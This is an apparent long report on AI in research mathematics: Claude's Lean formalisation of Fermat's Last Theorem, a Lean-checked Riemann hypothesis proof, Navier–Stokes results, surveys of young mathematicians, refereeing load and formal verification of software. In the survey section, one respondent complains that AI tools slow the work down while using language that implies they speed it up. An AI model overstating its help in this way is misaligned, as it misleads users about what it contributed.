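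The log should be read with some caution, since Claude chose most of the excerpts and Anthropic has not verified the mathematics in them. But it records some forecasts that anyone can compare with the outcome. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, and they finished the step that evening. On the tenth day, a step that one agent had estimated would take "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes.

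The run used about six billion output tokens, or some 200,000 for each theorem. That is roughly 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof, while a line of Lean is perhaps 20 tokens long, so the agents evidently spent most of their effort on reasoning and failed attempts. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, the output would cost $300,000. The agents also read a great deal, which would add to the bill. Anthropic says a smaller theorem needs much less. Agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

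Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved before the checking was quite finished. The platform had accepted each theorem on the assumption that the lemmas below it were true, which in principle could allow a circular proof, where lemma A depends on lemma B and B depends on A. The agents therefore fetched the whole tree again, recompiled it, and looked for circular dependencies, extra axioms and proofs that didn't match their statements. One agent expected the first result by the next morning and thought it would take about another week to combine everything into a single Lean project.

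Buzzard told Anthropic that the result was an extraordinary achievement and that such proofs were now robust enough to build on. A month and a half later, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, to which he contributed, said that this code probably had little lasting value. The two opinions are closer than they look, because nobody doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, and a formal proof of it is therefore worth having mainly for the definitions and lemmas that others can reuse. Anthropic says the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Buzzard is continuing his own project.

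### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Claude had a published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to follow, but there was none for the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, together with the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

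Alpöge described the work in a short note. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes long passages from it and gives the start and end dates of its timeline, 6 October and 16 November. The work started from an argument that OpenAI released on 6 October, which Alpöge recognised as a form of Stepanov's method with one powerful ingredient missing.

Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. If the polynomial vanishes with multiplicity ten at each solution, in the way that x² vanishes twice at 0, each solution counts as ten of the 1,000 zeros, and there can be at most 100 solutions. With enough multiplicity the limit becomes very sharp, which is how Stepanov proved a version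 of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves. It is unclear what multiplicity would mean for the primes, because mathematicians detect it by taking derivatives and nobody can differentiate a whole number.

By about 20 October Alpöge and Claude had chosen which sum over primes to study. Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where the same combination might succeed. There they imitated multiplicity with theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function on one mathematical structure into a similar function on another. Each lift plays the role of one more vanishing. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts.

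Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." He admits he has little mastery of the area of number theory used in the last part of the argument. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he also says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the proof. So, roughly, Alpöge chose the direction and recognised promising ideas, and Claude did most of the technical work and had at least one of the decisive ideas.

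This is one participant's account, published within days of the event, and Claude put the timeline together. The participant works for the company that makes Claude, and the announcement came a day after that company's stock-market debut. Alpöge calls the cynical interpretation of the timing false. These circumstances don't cast doubt on the theorem, which others have checked, but they make it hard to say who deserves how much credit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) regards Alpöge as perhaps the best individual at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of that success comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

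The case proves that such a collaboration can work, which few people expected this year, but a single success without a count of attempts doesn't show how often it works.

### Checking seventeen million lines

Alpöge published no paper. He drafted a prose version with Claude that was more than 250,000 pages long, but decided not to release it. Reading it at ten minutes a page would take about 21 years of full-time work. Instead he released Lean code in a 14-part archive. It has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and, by Maier's account, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments.

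Nobody had to write a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

```
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, z = -2 * (n + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number z, and z is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of z is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a finite value. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined this definition before there was any proof to check. That work is the fixed cost F in the theory section's formula, and for a problem this famous, other people had already done it.

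Most of the times in the next table come from Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code's help and published the results within hours of the announcement. The compile time, for a powerful rented server, comes from a Chinese news report, Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The "full export" is a single file of about 62 gigabytes that holds all the finished proof terms.

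| Check | Time and hardware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 21 hours on a large cloud server | No errors |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Finished about an hour and a half after the build | Accepted every file |
| nanoda, full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Accepted |
| con-leche, full export | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Accepted |
| lean4lean, file by file | Finished about five hours after the build | Accepted every file, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
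| Lean's own kernel, full export | Many hours on one thread | Still running on the morning of 22 November |

The con-leche run used about three and a half thread-hours, and nanoda used about 37. At five cents per thread-hour, these checks cost 17 cents and $1.85. Compiling the archive was far more expensive because Lean had to run all the tactics. It would cost $210 if the server cost $10 an hour. Even that is trivial compared with the six weeks that Alpöge and Claude spent finding the proof, whatever the computing cost.

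On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced full confidence in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to all four questions that Buzzard had posted nine days earlier. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's. The communities didn't wait for the slowest runs, which Maier reports were still going the next morning. By then several independent kernels had accepted the proof, so the delay mattered little.

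None of the work people did that day involved following the argument. They found machines with enough memory and shared their logs. Someone wrote the short file that contains Mathlib's statement and nothing of Alpöge's, for the comparison tools to use. They also had to interpret inconclusive results. For example, the version of con-leche that came with the latest Lean release refused the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer version. Much of the preparation was recent. Breitner had begun the work that led to con-leche only at the end of July. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which also finished on 21 November without errors.

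On 20 November, a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that one expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people, with the help of AI models, had found problems in it. Masullo didn't regard the draft as ready, so this is hardly a fair test of prose against Lean, but it does suggest that AI can now find gaps in a long prose proof quickly. If AI also becomes reliable at confirming that a proof has no gaps, Lean will lose some of its advantage.

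### From seventeen million lines to 76,000

Volunteers immediately tried to shorten the proof. Jay describes a project that mapped the archive and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. But deleting every line the final theorem didn't need would have removed only about 8%, and the volunteers never got their trimmed version to compile.

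On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a new version made with colleagues and Claude. They had rewritten the proof instead of trimming it. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the reader's edition has about 300,000 lines, including explanations. The compact edition compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine if Mathlib is already built.

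Sernau's version proves the same five theorems as Alpöge's, word for word. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the compact edition, and after five hours it reported that the statements matched and that six kernels had accepted the proof. Automated checking clearly saved a great deal of human work here. The rewrite took a few days, and nobody had to compare 76,000 lines with 17 million to check whether it had introduced errors. If both versions had been in prose, a referee would have had to check the second from the beginning.

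The rewrite also shows that the length of an AI-written proof is a poor measure of the mathematics in it. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the original but ran to more than a million lines, while the whole compact proof is 76,000 lines, about a fifteenth as long. Jay converts those 76,000 lines into fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, using the ratio between Alpöge's code and Claude's 250,000 pages. The conversion is very rough, since compact code packs more into each line and Claude's prose was wordy, but a seminar could study a text of about that length.

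There was no readable account yet. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to write a guide to the original proof for the zeta function alone. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims. It doesn't fully prove any of them, so the reader still has to rely on the Lean code for those. The shorter Lean version makes it more practical to look up a step, which may matter more than the faster checking, since there was already little doubt that the proof was correct.

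### The Navier–Stokes proofs

Two teams have now used AI to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in finite time. OpenAI's proof, from September 2026, allows an outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof without the force. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is the stronger result.

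Specialists believe OpenAI's result mainly because of the Lean version, whereas the Fermat formalization confirmed something that everybody already believed. It is much less clear how much Lean helped to find OpenAI's proof. The formal version reportedly took 17 hours, which suggests a separate stage after the discovery. Anthropic, by contrast, says that Claude has written the Lean version of many recent results alongside the proof, and seems to use the finished parts to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation. That is the company's impression, with no measurement behind it. No one has published a second attempt at any of these problems by the same system without Lean, so the cases can't show whether the proofs would have come later or not at all without it.

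Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from 20 November by how well people had digested them. All three came with Lean proofs. The most digested was a readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up. The Navier–Stokes blowup proof was second. It has a clear strategy of using a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proving that an exact solution lies close to it, but the write-up still needs a lot of work. The Riemann proof was the least digested and at the time existed only as code. The kernels accepted all three, so a proof's acceptance in Lean doesn't indicate how long mathematicians will need to absorb it.

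OpenAI and Buckmaster disagree about who deserves credit for the September result. Computational Complexity reports that Buckmaster posted hours before OpenAI's announcement about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, in a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Lean can't help settle this, because a formal proof contains no record of where its ideas came from.

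It can, however, show who had a complete proof by a certain date. According to Computational Complexity, mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow. Buckmaster had Lean proofs of the three results he made public in September, and held back a fourth, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because its Lean verification hadn't finished.

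## Surveys and testimony: where mathematicians' time goes now

Dozens of people helped confirm the Riemann proof within a day without having to understand it. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu recounts a talk in which Terence Tao divided work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion, the slow work of turning a correct proof into mathematics that people understand. AI now speeds up generation and Lean speeds up verification, but people still do most of the digestion. They also choose problems, read formal statements, write and referee papers, maintain shared libraries and decide who deserves credit.

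Mathematicians don't fill in timesheets, so there is no good measure of the hours each of these steps takes. The available evidence is personal estimates, surveys, and counts of papers and review requests.

### What a 50% gain implies

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger dynomight estimates the gain from current AI at about 50%, although AI can often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours. Proving theorems is only one part of the job, along with thinking of theorems to prove, writing them down and reorganising the result until it is clear. dynomight compares this to a flight from London to Rome, where a plane ten times as fast wouldn't shorten the whole journey by much because the passenger still has to get to the airport and wait to board.

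A gain of 50% means that the same work takes 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the time, so a third of the old hours have gone. If AI reduced some steps to nothing and left the others alone, those steps made up exactly a third of the old work. AI can't have eliminated more than that unless using it also created new work. If the automated steps still take some time, they must have been more than a third of the old work. Amdahl's rule gives their share as

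a = (1/3) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is how many times faster they have become. At k = 30, which is roughly hours turned into minutes, a is 34%. At k = 2 it is 67%. AI could even have taken over half of the old work, if writing instructions and checking answers now takes up a sixth as much time as the whole job once did.

If k is about 30, then AI that did the same steps instantly would raise the gain only from 50% to 53%. But dynomight expects the workflow itself to change, as it would if batteries suddenly cost 1% of what they do now.

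This is one person's impression, and dynomight can't compare it with the same projects done without AI. It's also unclear what "more productive" covers. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes finally returning to years of notes on ideas saved for later. Such work adds to a mathematician's output but saves no time on projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

People may also notice how quickly an answer arrives and forget how long it took to check. In a survey of young mathematicians described below, one respondent complained that AI tools often slow the work down "while using language that implies it is speeding me up", and that verifying an answer often takes longer than working it out. Another reported writing code dozens or hundreds of times faster with AI but couldn't review all of it. Neither measured the time, so both accounts are about equally weak evidence.

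### What young mathematicians use AI for

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), MIT mathematicians Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 people between 17 September and 8 October, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. They distributed the survey through colleagues' department mailing lists and by word of mouth. They describe it as an informal temperature check, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer.

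Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) gives several figures from the survey's charts. Its percentages for how people use AI cover only the 227 people who answered that question. Most of those who skipped it hardly use AI, so the last column below counts them as non-users.

| Use of AI | Share of the 227 who answered | Rough share of all 268 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | 85% | 72% |
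| Finding errors | 68% | 58% |
| Proving specific results | 54% | 46% |
| Producing complete proofs | 13% | 11% |

By early autumn 2026, perhaps one young mathematician in nine had used AI to produce a complete proof, while most used it to find papers and mistakes. Headlines about solved problems poorly reflect ordinary use, at least among students.

OpenAI has more detailed records of a different group. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, including mathematicians, who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking the AI to clarify or revise its output, and did so more often when the task required more expertise.

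These are counts of messages, so they are weak evidence of how scientists spend their hours. A scientist can spend a day checking a proof with pencil and paper without sending a message. Two of the three researchers work for OpenAI, and the third is a paid contractor there. Everyone they studied had chosen to sign up.

The theory section's third prediction was that people would shift their time to work the checker doesn't cover. Some of the testimony fits. One of the young mathematicians reported that proving a lemma that once took a few days now takes an hour, leaving more time to think about how to organise and streamline ideas. Another reported spending less time on details and more on formulating problems. But AI helped both without any formal proof, so their accounts are as much evidence for the effect of easier proving as for that of easier checking. The second also expected AI to overtake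 people at those remaining tasks within a year.

Other respondents have lost time. One needed to understand a paper written entirely by AI before continuing with a project, but couldn't work out what the main theorem claimed. None of the paper's human authors could explain it, and the project had stalled for several weeks. The same respondent had already lost the incentive to work on at least two other projects because AI might solve them first.

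### More papers to referee

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for Epoch AI, reports that 4% of new math papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before refereeing, acknowledged AI use in April 2026, and 25% did in August. In 6% of the August papers, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may come from more disclosure rather than more use, since some authors who didn't mention AI in April may already have used it.

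De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read every new submission in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September. Of the 152 papers, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, eight reported using it only for tasks such as language or typesetting, six reported using no AI, and 85 had no statement. If all the statements were honest, between 35% and 91% of the papers used AI for the mathematics, depending on how many of the 85 did. De Bie thinks the lower figure probably underestimates the real use. The publisher Springer has told at least one journal's editors that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year.

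*Proofs and Prompts*, a blog on AI and mathematics, is publishing a series on how journals should respond to the extra refereeing. Kretschmer (2026) argues there, in *On AI Disclosures*, that journals and conferences should require authors to describe their use of AI in detail. Referees would then know where to look for problems, but they would still have as much to read. One young mathematician was insulted when several professors sent over AI-generated proofs to check, because this turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". In the survey, strain on reviewing was one of the three concerns that people with different opinions of AI agreed on most.

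AI may also make prose easier to referee. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. Gehrunger also compared how often claims have counterexamples in 656 papers posted before August 2026 and 137 from August and September.

| Worst problem found | Before August | August and September |
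|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| A gap in the wording, with the intent clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last row compares 39 earlier papers that had a major error with two newer ones. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 newer papers would have had a major error, so the drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but two cases are too few to measure it well. The drop may also overstate the improvement. If authors had checked their papers with the same kind of model that Gehrunger's search used, they would have removed the errors that the search could find, and the errors that neither check could find would remain.

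When an argument looks promising, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find mistakes in it. Their objections save time, but Idrissi still reads the argument critically, because the models' errors aren't independent and their agreement doesn't settle whether it is right. Lean is more reliable, but Idrissi's routine doesn't require anyone to write a formal statement, so it may be the better choice for an ordinary lemma.

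### Formal proof in everyday research

Mitchell Taylor's first two papers took a month to put into Lean, and more than a dozen mathematicians in the same community have since verified their own. Taylor also describes using Lean while a paper is still being written. A typical long paper on partial differential equations has more than 100 pages and five or six largely separate parts that must all fit together at the end. Collaborators formally check each part as they finish it, creating "checkpoints". They can then take more risks with the rest of the paper because they know the finished parts are sound.

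This is perhaps the clearest testimony that easy checking changes how people do mathematics before a proof is complete. It comes from an enthusiast with access to the best models and doesn't measure the time saved, but it fits how the volunteers divided up the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

People still have to maintain the code. David Muñoz-Lahoz, one of Taylor's colleagues, formalized the core theory of Banach lattices, a kind of ordered space studied in analysis, as a reusable Lean library within two months, and now maintains it and teaches others to contribute. Another colleague, Lukas Liehr, learned Lean in a few weeks and has since produced several million lines of code. Reviewing all of it line by line, as experts do for Mathlib, would take far longer than writing it did.

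In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes the review queue at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine whose maintainers must approve each proposed change to the code. The queue grew from about 300 open proposals in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. The number of people submitting their first proposal each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 proposals in under three hours. If a careful review took an hour, reviewing all 12 would take more than four times as long as opening them did.

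Maintainers can run a program's tests automatically, much as Lean can check a proof, but the queue still grew. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or a problem nobody has. A mathematical library can likewise fill up with correct theorems that nobody needs. Rejecting any one of them takes little work, but a few million lines of them would take a lot.

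### Credit and secrecy

When a person asks an AI system hundreds of questions and ends up with a proof, it isn't clear who proved the theorem. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, lists people who might deserve credit, such as whoever chose the problem, wrote the prompts, guided the search or picked out the final argument. Trombetti's answer is a website where mathematicians can openly discuss, correct, attribute and eventually validate AI-generated results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, is an earlier response to such problems. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* adds the related problems of who is responsible for an AI proof's errors and how to tell whether the proof is new. Checking a proof in Lean can't settle these questions, and it couldn't settle the Navier–Stokes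 dispute either.

Uncertainty about credit has led people to hide their work. Several young mathematicians wrote that they are now reluctant to share unfinished results. In one case, a visiting student heard a research group present a problem it was working on, had an AI system solve it, and sent the proof to the group's leader. Another respondent thinks it is no longer possible to publish partial results, because someone may quickly publish the full solution. If mathematicians talk to each other less, the field loses some of the benefit of faster proofs.

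Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, wants institutions to decide now which activities they value and to reward them in this year's hiring, so that young mathematicians don't keep competing on the number of papers. That competition predates AI. Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, blames the profession in *Slow Maths* (2026) for long rewarding productivity and reputation over substance, and describes AI as "doping" in a race that was already frantic.

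### The dispute about understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medallists published a joint declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text and names the signatories, who include Pierre Deligne, Simon Donaldson, Maxim Kontsevich, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska, Efim Zelmanov and Tao. A week later, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration.

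The signatories argue that the primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. Solving problems used to be a good proxy because nobody could settle a famous problem without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. AI can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. The signatories fear that a flood of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also object that companies announce results too hastily to cite earlier work properly. They accept that AI could help people understand mathematics, and say the outcome depends largely on who controls it.

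The idea is much older than language models. William Thurston, a Fields Medallist, argued in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that a mathematician's job is to help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is one part of it. David Bessis's book *Mathematica* similarly treats mathematics mainly as a way of training intuition. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who need mathematics can't just submit questions and collect answers, because without understanding they don't know which question to ask. On this view, understanding is a bottleneck even for people who care only about applications.

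The opponents of the declaration accept that understanding matters. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on work that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs, as they have done with the longest human ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that many recent statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs with the purpose of research. He thinks research should aim to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries, and that leaving problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working doesn't do that.

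The Fields medalist Freedman, in *Mathematicians* (2026), advises colleagues to let AI teach them everything it can about a problem and then push it until it gets stuck. If the AI solves the problem outright, he says, the problem wasn't hard enough. Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), is extremely excited about the future of the field but thinks many colleagues are grieving.

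Evidence could settle the disagreement over whether AI will do the explaining as well. It already helps readers with individual papers. One young mathematician understands papers much faster because most questions no longer have to wait for a meeting with an adviser. Another asks AI to go through arguments step by step but feels that this is "making me stupider", since skipping the struggle makes the next paper harder to read. AI has done worse at explaining long new proofs. Avigad and colleagues call most of the prose in OpenAI's October release impenetrable, although a far shorter version of the Riemann proof, with explanations, appeared within days.

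Better explanations would make proofs quicker to understand, but understanding them would still take more work than checking them. Once a kernel has checked a proof, everyone can rely on the result, but each person who wants to understand the proof has to do so separately. In *Fast math/slow math*, Antieau (2026) counts reading a single paper over several months among the pleasures of the job. At three months each, one such reader would need about 180 years to read the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release. dynomight also sees understanding as a limit on speed, but thinks people could go a lot faster than they do now before reaching it.

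### What the formalizers want

Avigad and colleagues, all experienced in writing formal mathematics, take a position between the two camps. They want nearly all of mathematics formalized eventually and expect AI to write much of it, checking each step with Lean as it goes. But they think a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it, and that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, because it uses up money and discourages people from doing the job well.

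They want people to generalise the formal definitions and lemmas, connect them to other fields, and find more elegant ways to set them up. Understanding and automation would then help each other, since an AI prover needs good definitions as much as a person does. They stress that other expert formalizers, including close friends of theirs, strongly oppose large-scale formalization with AI.

### What people built on

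People should build on results they can't follow if correct results are useful before anyone understands them, and should leave such results unused if understanding is the bottleneck. The cases so far are mixed.

| AI-generated work | What happened next | What the later work relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Mathematicians improved it, and disproved another old conjecture with related techniques | The method, which nine experts had explained |
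| Theorem on the zeros of the zeta function, from OpenAI's October release | Four other papers cite it | The statement |
| An argument in the same release | Alpöge and Claude developed it into the Riemann proof | The method, which Alpöge recognised |
| Lemmas in Claude's Fermat proof | Other agents used them to prove further lemmas | The statements |
| Math, Inc.'s sphere-packing code | The original team threw it away and started again | Nothing |
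| The finished Fermat code | Avigad and colleagues expect it to have little lasting value | Nothing so far |

AI agents routinely build on results that nobody has understood, and the Fermat run depended on this. A result can be cited once it has a clear statement and a reliable check. So the strongest claim on the understanding side, that nobody can use a result before understanding it, is false.

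The human mathematicians in the table instead took a method and applied it elsewhere, which required them to understand it at least in part. The unit-distance proof, which began as prose, led to more new human mathematics than the two bodies of formal code. Avigad and colleagues give two examples of AI work done well, this proof and Anthropic's work on the density of the zeta function's zeros, and say that mathematicians built on both.

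The comparison overstates the benefit of understanding, though. Experts explain the results that interest them, which they would be more likely to build on anyway. The sphere-packing and Fermat code proved theorems that everybody already believed, so there was little new to build on. All of this happened within about nine months, and mathematicians have sometimes taken decades to find a use for a result. The table therefore supports the formalizers' narrower claim that checked code is worth little to others unless someone has made it usable. The paper in the survey whose main theorem a reader couldn't parse has a simpler problem, because nobody can cite a theorem without knowing what it claims.

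### Who will do the digesting

Of the 266 young mathematicians who answered a question about their future, 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. Brandenberger and colleagues found this the survey's most striking result. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research. About 17% of all respondents were nevertheless paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

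People who say they might leave may not do so, and most of these respondents answered in the month after the Navier–Stokes announcement. But if digestion is now the slowest stage, a shortage of people willing to do it would slow the field further, however many theorems AI proves.

Thurston's essay describes a precedent from the 1970s, when he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. Within a few years many mathematicians had left the subject, and some were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was finishing it off. He didn't think the interesting questions had run out. Looking back, he thought he had supplied theorems when other people wanted ways to understand the subject, and in later work he spent much more time explaining how he thought.

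## Comparisons with fields where checking is easier or harder

Once a kernel has verified a new theorem, mathematicians can argue about whether anyone understands it without also arguing about whether it is true. Most other fields can't establish the truth of a result so easily. Fedorin (2026) observes in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that people elsewhere who use language models wonder whether their own work will change as much as mathematics has. If easier checking speeds automation, the answer should depend on how long it takes to find out whether a result is right, which ranges from microseconds for a factorization to months or years for a claim about an enzyme.

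### Proving that a program can't crash

Software is the field closest to mathematics in how its work can be checked, because proof assistants can check proofs about programs too. Before language models, very few people could put in the work such proofs required. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

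*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes. This testing, called fuzzing, can reveal a crash but can't show that there are none. There are 2^128 possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and a machine trying a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all.

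OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the team automatically converted each existing fuzz test into a formal specification, the software counterpart of a formal statement. Claude then proved, in the proof assistant Rocq, that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. The proofs are about the compiled machine instructions, so they also cover mistakes that the compiler might have introduced. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 tests across the 123 libraries and reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that a programmer wrote into the code as a safeguard).

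Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, calls formal verification the long-standing gold standard for correct software, but one that almost nobody could afford. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, Claude's 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. But machine-written proofs can be very wordy, as the Riemann proof showed, and Claude's theorems are much weaker than seL4's. The seL4 team proved that the system does what its specification requires, while Claude proved only that certain programs don't crash, which would be true even of a library that ignored its input and returned an empty file.

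Trying to prove that a program can't crash is also a good way to find bugs that make it crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

Nobody had to write 239 specifications by hand, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* explains why this matters. If people write a new specification for every program, their work grows in step with the number of programs. If they can instead design one generator that writes the specifications for a whole class of tasks, they do the hard part once. In the theory section's formula for the cost of a correct answer, the fixed cost F then spreads over n tasks, and the total for each becomes

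F/n + (g + v)/p

If designing the generator took $500,000 of experts' time, each test would cost about $2,100 with 239 tests and $50 with 10,000. Mathematicians can rarely spread design costs over many items like this, because most theorems make different claims. The 22 million questions about equational laws were an exception because they all have the same form.

### Small functions and larger systems

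Specifications that go beyond "doesn't crash" are harder to produce in bulk. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the programmer Adam Langley describes writing a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a widely used compression format. The decompressor builds a table of states, which specify the symbol to output and how many bits to read to find the next state. Programmers would normally test this code against the three sample tables in the format's official description. Langley asked for proofs that every table the decompressor builds has four properties. Several language models could write the proofs in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota on a $20 monthly subscription.

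One of the four properties is that, for any symbol that can occur and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that next state. Langley's example table has 16 states, five of which belong to the symbol B. Two of these lead to two next states each and the other three lead to four each, which makes 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 16, and every next state appears once. A fast decompressor relies on such facts, but in most languages they are written down only as comments, if at all.

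The proofs cover the function that builds the table, not the whole decompressor. The models also had to change Langley's code to make it easier to reason about, and the program runs ten times slower than the standard one. To get the speed back, Langley tried to have models prove that fast, low-level code behaves the same as the Lean version, but this worked only for tiny functions.

Companies that verify their own systems report similar savings. category.xyz describes a Rocq proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company estimates that more than 95% of the same work could now be automated. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, reports that formalizing a new protocol took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the ten times that experts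 often need. Most of the human effort went into definitions and statements rather than proofs. Both figures are the companies' own estimates, but they agree with what mathematicians report about their formal proofs.

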